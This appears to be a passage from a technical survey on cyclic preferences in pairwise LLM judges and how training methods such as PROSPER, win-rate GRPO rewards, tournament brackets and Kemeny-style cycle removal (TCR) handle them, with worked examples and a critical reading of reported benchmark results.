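In *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024) used response times to separate preferences from noise. People usually choose more slowly when they are nearly indifferent, which is also when random mistakes are most likely. If cycles came from noise, most should include at least one slow choice. But in two earlier datasets, 54% and 90% of the cycles contained only fast choices. A stricter analysis also found cycles that no model of transitive preferences with noise could explain. In the most frequent of these, people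 made a series of small trade-offs but reversed them when they saw the total change, much as the threshold rule predicts.

Whether a judge has cyclic preferences at any one moment matters less for training than for psychology, because a judge that changes its priorities between calls can lead the policy through the same cycle as one that always prefers the response that wins on more criteria.

Tversky also suggested that people are more likely to form an overall impression of each option when the options appear one at a time, and to compare them point by point when each criterion appears with both options side by side. If language models behave similarly, pairwise judging may itself encourage the point-by-point comparison that can produce cycles.

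### One verdict or one per criterion

If combining criteria causes cycles, judging each criterion separately should reduce them. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Back to Blackwell*, using 100 prompts from WildChecklists, a dataset of real user requests, each with a checklist written by a language model. A 7-billion-parameter model wrote several responses to each prompt, and Qwen3-14B compared them in two ways. In the joint version, the judge read the whole checklist and gave one verdict per pair. In the itemised version, it gave a separate verdict for each item.

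Zhang and colleagues measured how often the preferences contained a cycle and how often there was no Condorcet winner. Both were common when each prompt had enough responses. Itemising made them less common but did not eliminate them.

The itemised rates are averages over individual items, so they understate how often a prompt has at least one cyclic item. If each item independently had a 10% chance of a cycle, 65% of prompts with ten items would have at least one. Some of the remaining cycles may be noise. Others may still come from mixed criteria, because the instructions for judging a single item also included general criteria, such as whether the tone suited the request.

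Even if itemising removed every cycle, it wouldn't identify a single best response. One response could be the Condorcet winner on accuracy and another on clarity, so training would still need a rule for choosing between them.

### The Blackwell winner

*Preference learning along multiple criteria* (Bhatia, Pananjady and colleagues, 2021) proposed such a rule. Ideally, a policy would win at least half the time on every criterion against every opponent, but this is often impossible when criteria conflict. Developers therefore specify a target set of acceptable win rates. In a self-driving car example, one target set requires win rates of at least 40% on both comfort and speed. Another requires at least 30% on each, with the two rates adding up to at least 90%.

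A Blackwell winner is a policy whose win rates against its worst opponent are as close as possible to the target set. It is named after David Blackwell, who studied games with several payoffs in 1956. With one criterion and a target of at least one half, a Blackwell winner is the Nash equilibrium.

Bhatia and colleagues tested the idea on five driving policies. Fifty people compared the policies on five criteria, such as predictability and collision risk, and also gave an overall preference. Policy C was the equilibrium for the overall preferences and for all nine sets of fixed weights that the researchers tried. They then computed Blackwell winners for two target sets and asked 41 people to compare these with the original policies. The outcome depended on the target set, as 66% of people preferred one Blackwell winner to C, but 71% preferred C to the other. The first result has a p-value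 of 0.03, which is weak evidence when there were two chances to succeed.

The driving study's mixed policies switched between driving styles during a single trip, so passengers experienced a blend. This advantage may not carry over to language models, because a model that mixes an accurate but confusing response with a clear but inaccurate one gives each user only one of them. A Blackwell winner is more attractive when the model can also write a single response that does reasonably well on both criteria.

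### Why self-play doesn't carry over

With a single criterion, the preference game has the same value whichever player commits first. This fails when a policy's payoff is its win rate on its worst criterion. Suppose A always beats B on accuracy, and B always beats A on clarity. The policy gives A with probability p, and its opponent gives A with probability q. The policy's win rates are

accuracy: 1/2 + (p − q)/2,
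clarity: 1/2 − (p − q)/2.

The lower of the two is 1/2 − |p − q|/2.

If the policy commits first, the opponent can choose whichever response makes q furthest from p. The policy's best choice is p = 1/2, which guarantees only 1/4. If the opponent commits first, the policy can copy it and win half the time on both criteria.

Mixing A and B doesn't protect the opponent here, as it could in an ordinary game, because the payoff uses one criterion for the whole mixture, and the opponent's strengths on accuracy and clarity partly cancel. If the opponent could choose a separate criterion for each response, it could play A judged on accuracy half the time and B judged on clarity the other half. That would hold the policy to 1/4 even if the opponent committed first, and the two values would be equal again.

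Self-play always sets q equal to p, so every policy wins exactly half the time on both criteria. The even mixture therefore scores the same as a policy that always gives A, even though the latter loses every comparison with B on clarity. The even mixture is the Blackwell winner when the target is at least one half on both criteria, but no fixed weighting of the criteria singles it out. The equilibrium always gives A if accuracy has more weight and always gives B if clarity does. With equal weights, all policies tie.

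### How PROSPER trains a policy

Zhang and colleagues' method, PROSPER, looks for a policy that does well on its worst criterion against a strong opponent. A KL penalty keeps the opponent close to the reference policy. On criterion k, the opponent tries to minimise

P_k(π ≻ π′) + τ · KL(π′ ‖ π_ref),

and the policy tries to make the lowest result over all criteria as high as possible. Zhang and colleagues call the solution a maximum entropy Blackwell winner. The penalty applies only to the opponent, so it doesn't stop the policy itself from moving away from the reference.

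The penalty makes it unnecessary to train a second model. The opponent's best reply has the formula

π′(y′) ∝ π_ref(y′) · exp(−P_k(π ≻ y′)/τ).

It gives more weight to reference responses that often beat the policy. Substituting this reply into the opponent's objective gives the policy's value on criterion k:

V_k(π) = −τ · log E[exp(−P_k(π ≻ y′)/τ)], with y′ drawn from π_ref.

When τ is large, this is close to the policy's average win rate against the reference policy. When τ is small, it is close to the policy's lowest win rate against any response the reference policy can give.

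PROSPER then finds the worst criterion for each prompt by computing V_k for each item on the checklist and picking the smallest. Checking single criteria is enough, even though the adversary could spread its weight over several, because V is concave in the weights and so a single criterion always gives the lowest value.

The final step updates the policy. For a response z, let g(z) be its win rate on the worst criterion against the opponent's best reply. PROSPER samples z from the current policy and z′ from the reference policy, then fits the new policy by least squares so that

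log(π_new(z)/π_t(z)) − log(π_new(z′)/π_t(z′)) ≈ η · [g(z) − g(z′)].

An exact fit would be a step of mirror descent, with g as the reward.

In the two-response example, suppose the policy gives A 80% of the time, the reference policy gives each response half the time, and τ is 0.1. The values are 0.47 for accuracy and 0.17 for clarity, so clarity is the worst criterion. The opponent's best reply gives B more than 99% of the time. Against this opponent, g is about 0.003 for A and 0.503 for B. With η = 1, the update lowers A's probability from 80% to 71%. Further updates lower it towards 50%, where accuracy and clarity have equal values.

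PROSPER avoids the circling of self-play because it recomputes the opponent's reply at every step, so the policy maximises one fixed, concave function rather than adapting to another changing policy. Near the even mixture, the policy may still jump back and forth as the worst criterion changes, but smaller steps reduce the jumps. Zhang and colleagues prove that after T steps, at least one of the policies is within about 1/√T of the best value, plus an error that depends on how accurately the regression fits and how well the reference policy covers the best policy's responses.

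The practical version uses a much weaker opponent. It estimates each value from two responses by the current policy and two by the reference policy, so the opponent can only change the weights of two sampled responses. Judging also took about 93% of the total GPU time, or about 50 hours on 16 GPUs for each pass through the data, because each pair needs ten judgments per checklist item, five in each order.

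### Results against checklist rewards

Zhang and colleagues trained models with 3 and 7 billion parameters and compared PROSPER with Reinforcement Learning from Checklist Feedback (RLCF). In RLCF, a judge marks each response separately on every checklist item, and the reward is a weighted sum of these marks. Each response gets a single reward, so the rewards can't form a cycle, although Zhang and colleagues say that the weighting can lead to intransitivity.

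They also tested two simpler versions of PROSPER. One used a joint verdict on the whole checklist, and the other replaced the adversarial opponent with the reference policy. GPT-5-mini judged the benchmark responses, and the AlpacaEval figures below are length-controlled.

| Method | Arena-Hard, 7B | AlpacaEval, 7B | Arena-Hard, 3B | AlpacaEval, 3B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | 42.4% | 25.3% | 20.6% | 12.8% |
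| RLCF | 42.5% | 17.2% | 22.8% | 11.6% |
| PROSPER, joint verdict | 44.2% | 38.2% | 22.9% | 7.4% |
| PROSPER, fixed opponent | 47.6% | 33.6% | 25.1% | 20.0% |
| PROSPER, full | 49.2% | 37.6% | 26.0% | 20.9% |

The full method came first in three of the four columns. The exception was length-controlled AlpacaEval with the 7B model, where the joint-verdict version scored 38.21% against 37.61%, a gap too small to mean much. Puzzlingly, with the 3B model, the joint version scored lower than the untrained starting model on the same benchmark. Repeated training runs would show whether the joint version is unstable or these differences are due to chance.

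The size of PROSPER's lead over RLCF depends partly on which implementation of RLCF is used. The table uses Zhang and colleagues' own version, which scored 17.2% on length-controlled AlpacaEval at 7B. The model released by RLCF's developers scored 28.1%, which reduces PROSPER's lead from 20.4 points to 9.5. RLCF also uses pointwise marks, so some of the lead may come from pairwise judging. Arena-Hard isn't a fully independent test, because Zhang and colleagues used it to choose how aggressively to filter the training pairs.

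The adversarial opponent is the part of PROSPER designed to handle cycles within a criterion. Compared with a fixed opponent, it added 1.6 points on Arena-Hard and 4.0 on AlpacaEval at 7B, and about one point on each at 3B. These gains could also come from harder comparisons, which would help even without cycles.

Qwen3-14B, the judge used in training, also compared the 7B policies on 500 new prompts. It preferred PROSPER's responses to the starting model's about three quarters of the time and to RLCF's about two thirds of the time. These rates average over checklist items, so they don't show whether PROSPER improved the worst item. A better test would report the lowest win rate on any item for each prompt, using a different judge and newly trained opponents.

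### The cost of serving the worst criterion

Maximising the lowest win rate across criteria can mean giving up a large gain on an important criterion for a small gain on a minor one. By this measure, a policy that wins 45% of comparisons on both accuracy and brevity scores higher than one that wins 90% on accuracy and 40% on brevity, although most users would probably prefer the second. RLCF's weights can make accuracy count for more. Bhatia and colleagues' target sets can too, for example by requiring 60% on accuracy but only 40% on brevity. PROSPER treats all checklist items equally.

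PROSPER can also select a criterion because its estimate is noisy. Suppose a policy's true win rate is 50% on each of ten items, and each estimate has an independent standard error of 10 percentage points. The lowest estimate will average about 35%, and PROSPER would train on that item even though the policy does equally well on all ten. Longer checklists make this problem worse. An item that the policy can't satisfy is a more persistent problem, because it may remain the worst criterion and prevent the policy from learning about the others.

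If a checklist repeats a requirement in different words, the worst criterion stays the same, but the result can change when a judge counts criteria or averages them equally. Checklists written by a language model may well contain such repetition.

The benchmarks give limited evidence about these drawbacks. Across five tests of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following, the 7B model's average fell from 72.6 to 71.7 after training with PROSPER. Its score on IFEval, which checks whether responses follow explicit instructions, fell from 71.2 to 69.5, but rose to 73.8 in the version trained with a fixed opponent. Both versions train on the worst criterion, so that rule alone doesn't explain the drop. Researchers could measure the rule's effect by comparing training on the worst criterion with training on a weighted average, using the same opponent and the same pairwise verdicts for each criterion.

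## Win rates within a group of responses as the reward

PROSPER and most self-play methods need their own loss functions, but developers can also train against a pairwise judge with ordinary GRPO by replacing the reward model's scores with each response's win rate against the rest of its group. Swamy and colleagues had already used this reward in SPO. On average, it turns GRPO into a form of self-play, so a cycle among the judge's top responses can keep the policy changing.

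### From comparisons to advantages

The policy samples G responses to a prompt, and the judge compares all G(G − 1)/2 pairs. Response i then receives the reward

r_i = (1/(G − 1)) · Σ P(y_i ≻ y_j), summed over the other responses j.

If the judge only names a winner, a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the standard deviation, as usual. The two scores in each comparison add up to 1, so the mean reward is always 0.5.

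In the running example, the judge prefers A to B 80% of the time, B to C 70% and C to A 60%. In a group with one of each, A gets a reward of 0.6, and B and C get 0.45 each. The standard deviation is 0.071, so the advantages are about 1.41, −0.71 and −0.71. The update makes A more likely, although the judge prefers C to A.

Now suppose the judge only names a winner and always names the response it prefers. Each response wins one comparison and loses one, so all three rewards are 0.5, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. If the judge instead samples its verdicts, so that it picks A over B in 80% of calls, only 36% of groups end in this three-way tie. A's average advantage is then about 0.24, while B and C each average −0.12.

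The tie also disappears if the group is unbalanced. In a group of two As, one B and one C, a judge that always names its preferred response gives C a reward of 0.67, each A 0.5 and B 0.33, if the comparison between the As counts as half a win for each. The policy then moves toward C, which beats A, the most common response.

NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes a stage of a large training run in which a judge model compares every pair of responses to a prompt. The developers combine the scores into rewards and adjust them for length. Like the judge in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), this one reasons about the strengths and weaknesses of both responses, then gives each a helpfulness score and ranks them. A response's score can depend on which response it is compared with, so these scores can produce cycles too. Comparing every pair takes considerable compute, because a group of 16 responses,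 the size that *Nemotron 3 Nano* used with GRPO, has 120 pairs.

### A Borda score against a moving pool

Within one group, the reward is a Borda score whose pool of opponents is the rest of the group. But those opponents are independent samples from the current policy, so the average reward of a response y over many groups is P(y ≻ π). Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the expected update is therefore

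E[(P(y ≻ π) − 1/2) · ∇ log π(y)], with y drawn from π.

Using win rates within a group of responses as the reward gives the same update as Nash-MD-PG when the policy plays itself and there is no KL penalty. A larger group makes the estimated win rate more precise but doesn't change its average.

The pool changes as the policy changes, so once the policy mostly gives A, C earns the highest reward. A frozen pool with equal numbers of A, B and C would give A the highest reward at every step, and without a penalty the policy would collapse to A.

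The difference matters even without a cycle. In the earlier example of five people choosing a colour, blue is the Condorcet winner but red has the highest Borda score. If the policy starts with equal probabilities, the average rewards are 0.63 for red, 0.57 for blue and 0.30 for green. Green therefore becomes rarer, and once its probability falls below 20%, blue has a higher average reward than red. Self-play converges to blue as a result, but training against a frozen pool with equal shares of the three colours converges to red because the average rewards stay at their starting values.

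*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) uses a frozen copy of the starting model as the judge throughout training, but the responses it compares come from the current policy, so the pool changes as the policy does. The judge considers one item of a marking scheme at a time. The newest item gets half the weight in the reward, and the earlier items share the other half. While the weights stay fixed, this is self-play on a weighted average of the judge's preferences, and that average can be cyclic even if the judge ranks responses consistently on every item.

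When the top responses do form a cycle, ordinary gradient steps have the same problem as the multiplicative updates analysed earlier. If the policy has one adjustable parameter per response, small steps near the equilibrium make the policy circle it and slowly drift away. A KL penalty toward a fixed reference policy can make it spiral inward instead.

### Dividing by the standard deviation

Near the equilibrium, the win rates of the responses in the mixture all approach 0.5, so the updates should shrink. GRPO prevents this because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which gives noise as much influence as real differences, as it does with pointwise marks.

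Suppose a judge names a winner in every pair of eight equally good responses. The 28 wins average 3.5 per response, so the totals can't all be equal. Even in the most balanced outcome, four responses have four wins and four have three, and GRPO gives the first group an advantage of +1 and the second −1.

In ArenaRL, Zhang and colleagues criticise pointwise marks because GRPO amplifies their noise in this way, but their own reward also has a fixed spread. They rank the responses and assign evenly spaced rewards from 1 down to 0. In a group of eight, the top response always gets an advantage of 1.53 and the bottom one −1.53, however close they are in quality. They defend the method by arguing that comparisons rank responses more accurately than pointwise marks do.

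The division also changes the balance between the reward and the KL penalty. Dividing the rewards by their standard deviation σ has the same effect as dividing the step size by σ and multiplying the penalty's weight τ by σ. In the balanced group of A, B and C, σ is 0.071, so a penalty with τ = 0.1 acts like one with τ = 0.007. As the rewards move closer together, the steps become larger and the penalty weaker, and both make it harder for the policy to settle.

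In small groups, dividing by the standard deviation can even move the equilibrium. With groups of two and a judge that reports its preference as a probability, rewards of 0.8 and 0.2 become advantages of +1 and −1, and so do rewards of 0.51 and 0.49. The policy trains as if the judge always chose its preferred response, and the equilibrium becomes 1/3 each for A, B and C instead of 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2. The distortion should be weaker in larger groups, where each reward averages over several opponents.

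### Anchors

The scheme with the fewest comparisons compares every other response with a single member of the group, so a group of eight needs seven comparisons instead of 28. *Writing-Zero* (2025) uses a version called Bootstrapped Relative Policy Optimization (BRPO) to train a writing model. BRPO picks one response at random as the anchor and gives each of the others a positive or negative advantage depending on whether it beats the anchor. These advantages average zero over many groups, so BRPO doesn't normalise them. Jia and colleagues use the same kind of anchor to train with the Open Rubric System.

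In a cycle, the anchor decides the winner. If the judge always names the response it prefers, the example gives:

| Anchor | Beats the anchor | Loses to the anchor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | C | B |
| B | A | C |
| C | B | A |

Each response gains once and loses once, so the three updates cancel on average, consistent with the three-way tie when all pairs are compared. In general, a random anchor is a sample from the current policy, so a response's chance of beating it is again P(y ≻ π). The expected update is therefore still that of self-play, but individual updates are noisier. For eight evenly matched responses, the result of a single comparison has a standard deviation of 0.5, compared with 0.19 for a win rate over seven comparisons.

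*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) reduces position bias by judging each pair in both orders. For eight responses, this takes 14 calls if the other seven are each compared with a randomly chosen anchor, and 56 if all pairs are compared. The anchor's reward is its average score over all its comparisons.

Training against an anchor is self-play only if the anchor is a random sample from the policy. Zhang and colleagues generate their anchor by always choosing the most probable next token. Suppose the policy is at the equilibrium and this procedure returns C, the most common response. B beats C 70% of the time, so training makes B more likely and moves the policy away from the equilibrium.

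### Brackets

A knockout bracket for eight responses also takes seven comparisons, but strong responses can meet early and eliminate each other. Zhang and colleagues found that the results depended heavily on the draw. In a cycle, the draw can determine everything. Add a fourth response, D, that loses to the other three:

| First-round matches | Final | Winner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A–B and C–D | A–C | C |
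| A–C and B–D | C–B | B |
| B–C and A–D | B–A | A |

ArenaRL therefore seeds the bracket. It first scores the responses against an anchor, then matches the highest seed with the lowest. The whole procedure takes 14 comparisons for eight responses. Seeding helps when there is a true ranking, but in a cycle the result still depends on the anchor. If D wins 10% of its comparisons and win rates set the seeds, A wins the bracket when the anchor is A or B, and B wins when the anchor is C. C doesn't win with any of these anchors, although it has the largest share of the equilibrium.

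Yang and colleagues' Tournament-GRPO instead repeats the bracket several times, each with a new random draw, and gives a response one point for each match it wins. Another version shows the judge four responses at once and keeps two, so each repeat with eight responses takes three judge calls.

Random draws may have an advantage under a cycle, because later opponents have already won a match. In a bracket of four, a response z appears as a second-round opponent with probability 2π(z) · P(z ≻ π). This is the distribution the policy would have after a step toward its current winners, so the second round works like the trial update in EGPO. At the equilibrium, every response wins half its matches in both rounds. Near the equilibrium, rewarding the number of wins makes the policy spiral inward if the steps are small, the judge samples its verdicts, and training doesn't divide by the standard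 deviation. With small multiplicative updates in the running example, one loop roughly halves the divergence from the equilibrium. This follows from a linear approximation, and the experiments on brackets don't test it.

### Live matching

In *Reasoning Arena*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) use comparisons only where an exact checker gives no signal. They train an 8-billion-parameter model on problems with checkable answers. If all eight attempts at a problem are right, or all are wrong, ordinary GRPO gives each an advantage of zero, so they send these groups to a judge that compares the reasoning.

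As soon as an attempt finishes, the judge compares it with the best, median and worst of those already ranked. Eight attempts take at most 18 calls to the judge, with one for the second attempt, two for the third and three for each of the last five.

A raw share of wins would now be unfair, because some attempts meet stronger opponents than others. The researchers therefore fit Bradley–Terry scores to the completed comparisons and use those as rewards. This corrects for opponents' strength if the judge's preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. But if the preferences form a cycle, which attempt gets the highest reward depends on which comparisons are missing, and so can depend on the order in which the attempts finish.

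| Scheme | Comparisons for G responses | For eight | What can decide the winner of a cycle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All pairs | G(G − 1)/2 | 28 | strength of the preferences; a tie if only wins count |
| Random anchor | G − 1 | 7 | choice of anchor |
| Seeded bracket | 2G − 2 | 14 | anchor used for seeding |
| M random brackets | M(G − 1) | 21 if M = 3 | the draws |
| Live matching | at most 3G − 6 | 18 | order of finishing |

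### How well the cheaper schemes train a policy

Zhang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to plan trips, using five ways of ranking the eight responses in each group. The table shows how often two judges preferred the trained model's plans to those of a fixed baseline. The Swiss system matches responses with equal records in each round, and double elimination removes a response after its second loss.

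| Ranking scheme | Comparisons | Win rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before reinforcement learning | none | 16.4% |
| Anchor | 7 | 27.8% |
| Swiss system | 12 | 28.3% |
| Double elimination | 14 | 30.2% |
| Seeded bracket | 14 | 32.5% |
| All pairs | 28 | 32.9% |

Every scheme clearly improved the model, but the differences between the schemes are less certain. With 250 test prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about three percentage points, which is too large to distinguish the seeded bracket from all pairs or double elimination.

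In the main experiment, ArenaRL reached 41.8%, while GRPO with pointwise scores stayed at 16.4%. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pairwise judging, because ArenaRL's judge also read the model's reasoning and tool use, whereas the pointwise judge saw only the final answer.

The research-report experiment by Yang and colleagues is better controlled, because its runs differed only in how they turned the judge's feedback into a reward. The table compares the results of judging every pair of responses with those of running repeated knockout brackets.

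| Reward | Judge calls per prompt | After one pass | After two passes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All pairs | 28 | 46.25 | 50.57 |
| 1 bracket | 7 | 42.40 | 50.20 |
| 2 brackets | 14 | 51.01 | 52.96 |
| 3 brackets | 21 | 52.28 | 47.81 |
| 4 brackets | 28 | 46.33 | 55.04 |
| 8 brackets | 56 | 46.98 | 53.84 |

After one pass, three brackets beat all pairs by 6.03 points with 21 calls instead of 28, and training took 68 hours instead of 89. But adding a fourth bracket removed almost all of the gain, and after two passes the model trained with three brackets scored lower than the one trained with all pairs. More brackets should make the reward less noisy, so it's hard to see why three would beat both one and four. Each score comes from a single training run, and chance differences between runs probably explain much of the pattern.

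The evidence is better for the version that shows the judge four responses at once. After one pass, a judge not used in training scored the models trained with one to four repeats of this version 3.1 to 7.6 points above the model trained on all pairs. On a benchmark of health questions, though, the models trained with one to four knockout brackets scored between 51.05 and 52.54, about the same as the 51.69 for all pairs. I think brackets can match all pairs with less computation, but it's still uncertain whether they improve quality.

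The number of calls is also a poor guide to running time. A single bracket needed seven calls per prompt and about 60 hours of training, while the pointwise methods averaged eight calls and 11 hours. Each bracket call processes several long reports, and each round must wait for the previous one.

In *Reasoning Arena*, live matching did as well as comparing all pairs, with average scores of 53.9 and 53.5 on six mathematics, science and coding benchmarks. The average was 51.3 when the judge scored the tied groups pointwise, and 46.3 with the exact checker alone. Comparing all pairs in every group, including those where the checker could already separate right from wrong, gave 51.6, so the judge was more useful as a supplement to the checker than as a replacement. Live matching used fewer judge calls than comparing all pairs, but its training steps took 25% longer on average.

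Win rates may also help for a reason unrelated to pairwise judging. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) trains image generators on win rates within a group. In one experiment, it kept a pointwise scorer but converted the scores into win rates by comparing the scores of every pair of images. Training directly on the scores had made the images drift toward a dark style, and the conversion greatly reduced this drift. The conversion preserves the order of the images but ignores the size of the gaps between their scores, so one extreme score can't dominate the group. Because each image has a single score, the comparisons can't form cycles.

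None of these experiments has separate results for prompts where the judge had a stable cycle. They show how well the schemes work on ordinary preferences, where a scheme that uses less compute only has to recover roughly the same ranking. Some methods also remove cycles from the comparisons before computing rewards.

### Choosing the best of four

Comparing all pairs doesn't always identify better responses than pointwise marks do. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) tested how well judges select the best of four responses. It measured recovery, which is 0% if the judge does no better than a random choice and 100% if it always selects the best response according to the reference labels.

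| Judge | Pointwise, 4 calls | All pairs, 6 calls | 4 of the 6 pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1-mini, 100 prompts | 26.2% | 12.3% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5, 40 prompts | 79.8% | 68.6% | 73.2% |

Comparing all pairs did worse with both judges and used more than twice as many tokens. But the samples are small, and both judges did slightly better with four of the comparisons than with all six, which suggests the results are quite noisy. GPT-5's pointwise recovery was 21.0% in the main test of 5,000 prompts but 79.8% here, so these 40 prompts may not be typical.

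In a much larger test with only two responses per prompt, Landesberg found the opposite. Across 7,000 pairs, GPT-5 recovered 61.2% of the possible gain when it compared the responses and 21.1% when it scored them separately. The separate scores tied in 59.8% of pairs, while direct comparison tied in 3.9%. Comparison helps most when scores are too coarse to separate the responses. If the scores already separate them well, errors in the pairwise verdicts can outweigh the benefit of comparing.

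The quality of the judge can matter as much as the way its verdicts are combined. In *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a random knockout bracket to choose one of eight pieces of creative writing. Against fixed reference responses, the chosen pieces won 55.6% of the time when the judge had learned only from whether its verdicts were correct, and 63.2% when it had learned from people's written reasons for their preferences instead. They used the bracket as a stand-in for training a policy with each judge, which would take more compute.

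Selection is an imperfect stand-in for training, though. Selecting a single response requires the judge to be right about that prompt, whereas random errors in GRPO's rewards partly cancel over many groups.

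## Removing cycles before training

A win-rate reward counts every verdict, including those that form a cycle. Another approach treats cycles as measurement errors and corrects the verdicts before computing rewards. This makes sense if the responses have a true ranking and the judge sometimes gets a comparison wrong. If the judge's preferences are cyclic, the correction replaces them with a ranking that misrepresents them.

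### The ranking that contradicts the fewest verdicts

The verdicts on a group of responses form a directed graph, with an arrow from the winner to the loser of each comparison. A ranking contradicts an arrow if it puts the loser above the winner. Removing every contradicted arrow also removes every cycle, because all the remaining arrows point down the ranking. The contradicted arrows are therefore a feedback arc set, which is a set of arrows whose removal breaks every cycle. The ranking that contradicts the fewest arrows gives the smallest such set.

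The Kemeny rule, a voting method from 1959, chooses the ranking that disagrees with the fewest individual votes, counted pair by pair. Suppose the judge in the running example compares each pair 100 times and prefers A to B 80 times, B to C 70 times and C to A 60 times. The six possible rankings contradict these numbers of verdicts:

| Ranking | Verdicts contradicted |
| --- | --- |
| A, B, C | 110 |
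| C, A, B | 130 |
| A, C, B | 150 |
| B, C, A | 150 |
| B, A, C | 170 |
| C, B, A | 190 |

Every ranking contradicts at least the minority verdicts on each pair, which total 20 + 30 + 40 = 90. The number of contradicted verdicts beyond these 90 is the sum of the majority margins that the ranking overrules, as Peters (2026) explains in *Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters*. The Kemeny ranking therefore removes cycles by dropping the arrows with the smallest total margin. Here it drops only C over A, which has a margin of 60 − 40 = 20.

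The rule has a statistical justification. If each verdict independently agrees with a true ranking with probability p, a ranking that contradicts k of N verdicts would produce those verdicts with probability p^(N − k) · (1 − p)^k. When p is above one half, the ranking that contradicts the fewest verdicts is the most likely to be true. With p = 0.8, each extra contradiction makes a ranking four times less likely.

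The Kemeny ranking also puts a Condorcet winner first whenever one exists, because moving that response to the top only removes disagreements between the ranking and the pairwise majorities. Cycles among the other responses therefore can't change which response comes first.

Finding the best ranking is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case in a reasonable time. Peters proves that it remains NP-hard even with only three voters, which had been an open question for 25 years. The AI model GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra found the construction behind the proof.

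The groups used in training are small enough that the difficulty doesn't matter. Eight responses have 40,320 possible rankings, and a computer can check them all almost instantly. A faster method builds the best order for each subset of responses from the best orders for smaller subsets. Eight responses have only 256 subsets, while 64 have about 18 quintillion.

### Topological Consensus Rewards

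Liu and colleagues use this idea in a training method called Topological Consensus Rewards (TCR). It has five steps:

1. The judge compares every pair of responses in the group. Each win adds an arrow, and a tie adds none.
2. A greedy procedure orders the responses. It moves any response with no losses to the top and any with no wins to the bottom, then repeats this with the rest. When neither kind remains, it takes the response with the most wins minus losses and puts it next from the top.
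3. TCR drops every arrow that points up this order.
4. Each response scores its wins minus its losses among the remaining arrows.
5. GRPO turns the scores into advantages as usual.

The earlier judge ranks eight responses perfectly except that it prefers the worst to the best. The best and second-best responses each win six comparisons, so win rates give both an advantage of 1.29. Dropping the wrong verdict raises the best response's advantage to 1.42 and lowers the second-best's to 1.19.

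The greedy procedure may not find that repair. The top two responses also tie on wins minus losses, so which one it picks first depends on how the program breaks ties. If it picks the second-best first, TCR drops the correct verdict between the two and must then drop at least one more verdict to break the remaining cycles. An exact search would always drop the single wrong verdict, and it takes very little compute for a group of this size.

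When a group has no cycles or ties, TCR gives the same advantages as win rates. TCR gives a response with w wins in a group of G a score of 2w − (G − 1), and GRPO's normalisation removes the constant and the factor of 2. Any benefit from removing cycles must therefore come from groups that contain cycles.

Liu and colleagues simulated judges that make independent errors on groups of eight to twelve responses. About 85% of the arrows that the greedy procedure dropped were errors, compared with 20% of all arrows. Elsewhere, the paper gives the first figure as 50% to 70%. The simulations assume a true ranking, so they can't show that a real judge's cycles are errors.

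### Results against win rates and Elo

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B with GRPO and Qwen3-8B with a variant called GSPO, both on 1,000 user requests with Qwen3-32B as the judge. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over five runs. GPT-4.1 judged both benchmarks. The Elo reward fits ratings to the same pairwise verdicts.

| Reward | Arena-Hard, 14B | Arena-Hard, 8B | MT-Bench first turn, 14B | MT-Bench first turn, 8B |
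| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | 49.1 ± 0.5 | 49.2 ± 0.6 | 7.31 ± 0.04 | 6.58 ± 0.06 |
| Pointwise marks | 48.4 ± 0.9 | 50.2 ± 1.1 | 7.93 ± 0.07 | 7.32 ± 0.13 |
| Win rates | 51.6 ± 1.0 | 51.9 ± 0.8 | 7.58 ± 0.11 | 6.89 ± 0.16 |
| Elo | 52.0 ± 1.1 | 50.9 ± 1.5 | 7.87 ± 0.06 | 7.31 ± 0.10 |
| TCR | 52.9 ± 1.1 | 52.5 ± 1.0 | 8.06 ± 0.10 | 7.46 ± 0.08 |

On Arena-Hard with the 14B model, TCR leads win rates by 1.3 points and Elo by 0.9. With five runs per method, each difference has a standard error of about 0.7, so neither is statistically significant at the 5% level. With the 8B model, TCR leads win rates by only 0.6 points.

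The case is stronger because TCR beat win rates with each of four different judge prompts, by 0.8 to 1.7 points. The average lead was 1.2 points, with a standard error of about 0.3 if the runs are independent. On MT-Bench, TCR's leads over win rates are also much larger than the variation between runs. But pointwise marks beat win rates there too, so the win-rate models may have done badly for reasons unrelated to cycles.

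TCR's small advantage is therefore probably real, but it may not come from removing cycles. With the most cautious judge prompt, only 2.3% of test sets of four responses contained a cycle, yet TCR still led win rates by 0.8 points. Training groups may contain more cycles than those test sets, especially if the groups are larger, but 0.8 points is still a lot to gain from correcting a few groups.

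HodgeRank, another method in the same experiments, strengthens this doubt. It fits one score per response by least squares and doesn't remove any arrows. When the judge has compared every pair, the fitted score is wins minus losses, divided by the group size. After normalisation, this is the same as a win rate that counts a tie as half a win. HodgeRank nevertheless scored 52.5 on Arena-Hard, against 51.6 for win rates and 52.9 for TCR. Most of TCR's lead could come from chance or from how each method counts ties.

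Dropping a random arrow from each cycle scored 51.6, the same as plain win rates. This suggests it matters which arrows TCR drops, though the difference is again only about twice its standard error. A clearer test would count ties the same way in both methods and report how many training groups contained a cycle.

### What repair does to a stable cycle

In the running example, the Kemeny ranking (A, B, C) puts C last, although C has half the probability at the Nash equilibrium. A policy trained on that ranking without a KL penalty would always answer A, and C would beat it 60% of the time.

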